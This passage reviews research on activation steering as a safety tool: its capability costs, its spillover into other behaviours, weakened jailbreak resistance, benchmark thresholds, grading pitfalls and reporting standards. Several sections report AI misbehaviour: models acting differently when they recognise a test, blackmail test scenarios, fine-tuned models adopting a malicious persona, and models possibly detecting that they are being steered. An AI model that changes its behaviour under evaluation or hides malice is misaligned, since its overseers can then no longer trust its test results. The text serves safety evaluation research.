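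### Is there a usable middle range?

Many uses of steering don't require near-certainty. A developer who wants a somewhat less sycophantic model might accept a setting that halves sycophancy but lowers accuracy by two points. In 55 of Raj's 56 cases, some steering was possible without reducing capability by more than three points. Steering can also help when someone else controls the prompt, as in the tests where it restored much of a model's honesty under a malicious system prompt.

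Selective steering widens the range further. Siu and colleagues tested a gate that switches the intervention on only when a prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference direction. When they steered models to refuse less, the gated version was as effective as the strongest ungated version and had about as few side effects as a much more cautious one.

The main evidence for prompting is the SteerScope comparison, in which every activation method with a stronger effect also did more damage. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) call prompting the most accessible and effective alternative for closed models, whose activations outsiders can't change.

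Training is the other alternative to steering. Circuit breakers cut harmful compliance with almost no loss on benchmarks, and persona vectors can be applied during fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that gave malicious answers to all kinds of questions after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice. Further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples stopped the malicious answers from a model trained on insecure code, by the paper's main measure, though some other bad behaviours took much longer to fade. Training has side effects too. Siu and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences can make models more sycophantic, and that fine-tuning on unrelated data can weaken safety.

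The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are considering different uses of steering. If a prompt or a short training run is available and works, there is little reason to accept the capability loss from a steering vector. Steering makes more sense for quick, reversible adjustments and for experiments. None of the evidence supports relying on steering alone where a single failure would be serious.

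### Spillover into other safety behaviours

Siu and colleagues measured how much steering one safety-related behaviour disturbs others. They tested three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 18 datasets covering nine areas, from refusal and hallucination to political views. They used five steering methods, three that add vectors and two based on ablation, to try to reduce refusal, hallucination or social bias. For each method they chose the layer and strength that worked best on validation data, after discarding any setting that shifted next-token predictions on ordinary prompts by a KL divergence of more than 0.1.

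Their measure of side effects is

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d' - y_d\right)^2}$$

where $y_d$ and $y_d'$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering, over the $n$ datasets outside the target area. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling, but one figure can describe very different situations. If one of 16 datasets moves by 40 points and the rest stay put, the result is 10 points, the same as if all 16 had moved by 10.

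Steering changed reasoning by less than 2% on average, whichever behaviour it targeted. Social behaviours (such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations) and normative judgement (moral and political questions) changed by more than 10% on Llama 3.1 8B and about 5% on the other two models. Individual results were far worse, with losses of up to 76% on social behaviours and up to 26% on commonsense morality. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by as much as 28% to the left in one case and 25% to the right in another.

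These results may understate how much steering harms reasoning. The filter had already removed the most disruptive settings, and when Siu and colleagues dropped it, overall side effects often more than doubled. The main reasoning tests are also multiple-choice, and in Raj's experiments tests in that format failed to detect much of the damage to written arithmetic. Even so, a developer who checked only multiple-choice reasoning tests would have missed the larger changes.

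The gate didn't always help. It switched on too often because prompts about social bias closely resembled ordinary prompts. Even with the gate, steering Llama 3.1 8B to stop contradicting the text it was given led it to answer some harmful requests and made its answers more biased and less moral. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that overlapping features cause the side effects, but they did not trace any of these effects inside the models.

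### Safe on plain requests, weaker under attack

Safety-trained models often refuse harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé tried to fix this with steering. They included examples of proper refusals when building their vectors so that steering would preserve those refusals. For each vector, they chose the strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests that sound harmful and compliance with harmful ones, without considering general ability or jailbreaks.

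The table shows scores before and after steering with a difference of means. The safety scores come from a classifier that judged the answers to harmful requests. The last column covers 100 of those requests with 25 different jailbreak texts added.

| Model | Complies with suspicious but harmless requests | MMLU | GSM8K | Safety, plain requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
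| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92% | 55 → 48% | 45 → 50% | 97 → 93% | 55 → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 94% | 62 → 59% | 19 → 18% | 88 → 86% | 60 → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100% | 49 → 50% | 31 → 32% | 95 → 87% | 92 → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81% | 29 → 29% | 0 → 0% | 92 → 96% | 60 → 44% |

The models mostly kept their general ability, though the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Llama 8B's seven-point fall on MMLU was not statistically significant with 500 questions, but it may still be real. Gemma scored zero on arithmetic, mainly because its answers were in the wrong format, so the test could not show a decline. The loss of resistance to jailbreaks is much clearer, and it appeared with all five steering methods on all four models.

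For the two Llama models, the shape of the behaviour curve explains most of the contrast between the last two columns. Steering Llama 8B lowered the log-odds of a safe answer by similar amounts on plain requests (about 0.9) and under attack (about 1.2). The rate of safe answers fell only four points on plain requests, because the curve is nearly flat at 97%, but 28 points under attack, because it is steep at 55%. A test on plain harmful requests can therefore make a substantial shift towards compliance look trivial. The contrast on Qwen and Gemma must also have another cause, because safety on plain requests hardly fell or even rose.

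Goyal and Daumé offer a possible explanation. In Qwen, harmful requests with jailbreak text produced activations much closer to those of harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A vector that encourages compliance with harmless requests would therefore also encourage compliance with disguised harmful ones. They looked at only two dimensions of one layer, so this is suggestive at best. If this explanation is right, selective steering has a problem too, because a gate based on the same activations might miss the disguised requests, which are the most important to catch.

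These vectors all pushed towards compliance, and a vector for refusal might well have made the models more resistant to the same attacks. But the problem also occurs outside refusal. In a second experiment, vectors that made models rely more on supplied text also made them easier to mislead with irrelevant text. *Steering Externalities* reports that steering for benign purposes, such as better reasoning or formatting, can weaken a model's safeguards.

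### One setting, three requirements

A deployed model can't have its steering strength adjusted for each new situation. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, therefore fix one strength per method and require it to pass three tests:

- Control: the target answer's average probability must reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15, accuracy must rise by at least five points, and results must not vary too much between questions.
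- Capability: accuracy on general benchmarks may fall by at most two points.
- Robustness: under the worst of several altered prompts, the target answer must keep at least 80% of its probability.

Complete results on refusal questions with two options are available for two methods, CAA and ITI, on four models. ITI takes its direction from a linear classifier. None of the eight method-model pairs passed even the first of the three tests.

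That sounds damning, but the thresholds account for part of it. A model that already gives the target answer with a probability of 0.90 can't gain another 0.15, so it would fail however well it behaved. The robustness test is harder still to interpret. Its worst case was always Base64, a code that turns the question into a string of letters and digits. These are the results for CAA:

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, question in Base64 | Share kept |
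|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% |

Guessing scores 0.5 on average, so all four models were probably guessing because they couldn't read the question. Only Gemma passes, because steering had raised its score so little above chance that returning to chance was only a small drop. Milder changes are more informative. Giving the model a role, or numbering the options instead of lettering them, changed both methods' refusal scores by between −0.05 and +0.13. On hallucination questions, the same changes lowered scores by up to 0.15.

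The capability results are easier to trust. On Llama 2 7B, CAA left MMLU almost unchanged, while ITI lowered it by 5 points and a method based on principal components lowered it by 14. The formal rule for choosing a strength was based only on control, so it didn't limit the loss of capability. The chosen strengths, 1 for CAA and 20 for the other two, can't be compared without the lengths of the vectors. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a single setting also leaves out the rest of the trade-off curve.

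### When a damaged model looks safe, or malicious

Lost capability can also make safety tests misleading, because a model has to be fairly competent to do anything harmful. Suppose a blackmail test involves five steps, such as finding a compromising email and writing a credible threat, and an unsteered model gets each step right 98% of the time. If it attempts blackmail in half of the runs, it succeeds in about 45% of them. Now suppose steering lowers the success rate per step to 85%, but the model still attempts blackmail just as often. Successful blackmail drops to 22% of runs, so steering appears to have halved the danger.

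A grader can also make the opposite mistake and judge incoherent text to be malicious. Wang and colleagues had this problem with models they fine-tuned on human-written data, whose misalignment scores rose and fell with their incoherence. Some of the answers marked as misaligned were only odd or crude, such as the suggestion to keep a neighbour off the lawn by urinating on it every morning. Graders face the same difficulty with steered models, although these models were only fine-tuned.

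Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find 1,000 features that had become more active in malicious fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o. They steered the original model with each feature at 0.4 times the typical activation size and kept the 40 that produced the most malice. For those 40, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05 and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. The feature with the strongest effect represents a toxic persona, and steering against it reduced malice in the fine-tuned models.

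They also drew a new answer whenever one was garbled, off-topic, absurd or a refusal, so the misalignment score covers only valid answers. Suppose an unsteered model gives 100 readable answers, 20 of them malicious, and a steered one gives 12 malicious answers, 28 acceptable ones and 60 garbled ones. Steering has reduced the malicious share of all answers from 20% to 12%, but raised the malicious share of valid answers from 20% to 30%. The 40 valid answers may not be typical of what the model would have written if it had stayed coherent, so redrawing is reliable only when few answers are invalid, which the 10% cap ensures.

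The 10% cap on incoherent answers does not protect capability in general. A model can lose much of its arithmetic ability before its sentences become incoherent, and few developers would release a product in which one answer in ten made no sense. The cap is reasonable for finding out what a feature does, as Wang and colleagues wanted to. To claim that a steered model is less able or less inclined to cause harm, researchers also need to test it on a harmless task of similar difficulty, to check that it could still have carried out the harmful one.

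### How AI companies have used steering

Anthropic has used steering to investigate whether its models behave well partly because they recognise that they are being tested. Users never interact with the steered model in these experiments, so its loss of capability does not affect them, but it can still distort the results. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), suppressing the internal representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect on other tests.

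Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests, or that noticing that a request looks like a test may be part of how it recognises misuse anywhere. The spillover that Siu and colleagues found suggests a third explanation, that the vectors weakened refusal for reasons unrelated to tests. Control vectors help distinguish these explanations. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) repeated Anthropic's method on the open model GLM-5 with a blackmail scenario and, according to gentic.news, also tried many control vectors.

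Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested the method on a model they had trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often when it seemed to be under evaluation. Steering made the model write code during an evaluation as it would in deployment. They built the vector from the model before this training, so the vector could not simply encode the trained habit. Other models may respond differently. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open models towards and away from test awareness while monitoring their performance on other tasks, and found that the effect on safety varied between models.

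A model may detect that it is being steered, as *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* points out, and it is then hard to know whether its behaviour changed because it noticed. A vector's name can also be misleading. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, summarised by hugobowne in *White-Box Interpretability*, vectors for pleasant emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for unpleasant ones reduced them.

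Despite these difficulties, such tests are becoming more important. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved if it had not treated the situation as a test.

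Anthropic has also planned to use steering to weaken a publicly released model on purpose. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model was supposed to give less effective help with building highly capable AI. *Behold Mythos!* describes how the methods included steering vectors and users would not be told. Researchers and developers protested, and within 48 hours Anthropic changed the safeguard so that such requests visibly go to an older model, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Secret steering would have left users unable to tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake.

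### What a safety claim about a steered model should report

Researchers who claim that steering has made a model safer should report the relative dose, the layer, the tokens steered and how they calculated the typical activation length. Wang and colleagues, for example, used a relative dose of 0.4 at the middle layer of GPT-4o, so other researchers can work out that the push turned a typical activation by about 22° if the two were at right angles.

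To support the claim, a study should also report the target behaviour, cross-entropy, scores on a written reasoning test and the share of invalid answers at the same set of strengths, covering the full range from zero to visible breakdown. A strength that looks fine when tested alone may be just below the point where performance drops steeply, and the SteerScope tests in Korean and Chinese suggest that a change of language can be enough to cause that drop.

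Some tests must come from outside the data used for tuning. In *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a direction meant to detect evaluations separated them from real use with a score of 0.99 on new questions in familiar wording, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With new wording it scored 0.81, against about 0.64 for controls such as random directions and prompt length. A developer should also hold out whole types of attack, since Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning on known jailbreaks may not protect against new ones. There must also be enough tests. If a model shows no failures on 100 independent harmful prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, and supporting a claim of 99.9% safety would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

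Finally, researchers should run the same tests with random vectors. *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* includes one of the same length as the vector under study, but a single random vector could be unusually harmful or harmless by chance. With 20 random vectors, a learned vector that had no special effect would outperform all of them only about one time in 21. Matching length may also be too weak a control, as the GPT-2 results suggest. A stricter control is to rescale the random vectors, as Raj does, so that they disrupt unrelated text as much as the learned vector does. If these vectors reduce harmful behaviour just as much, the apparent gain in safety probably comes from general damage.
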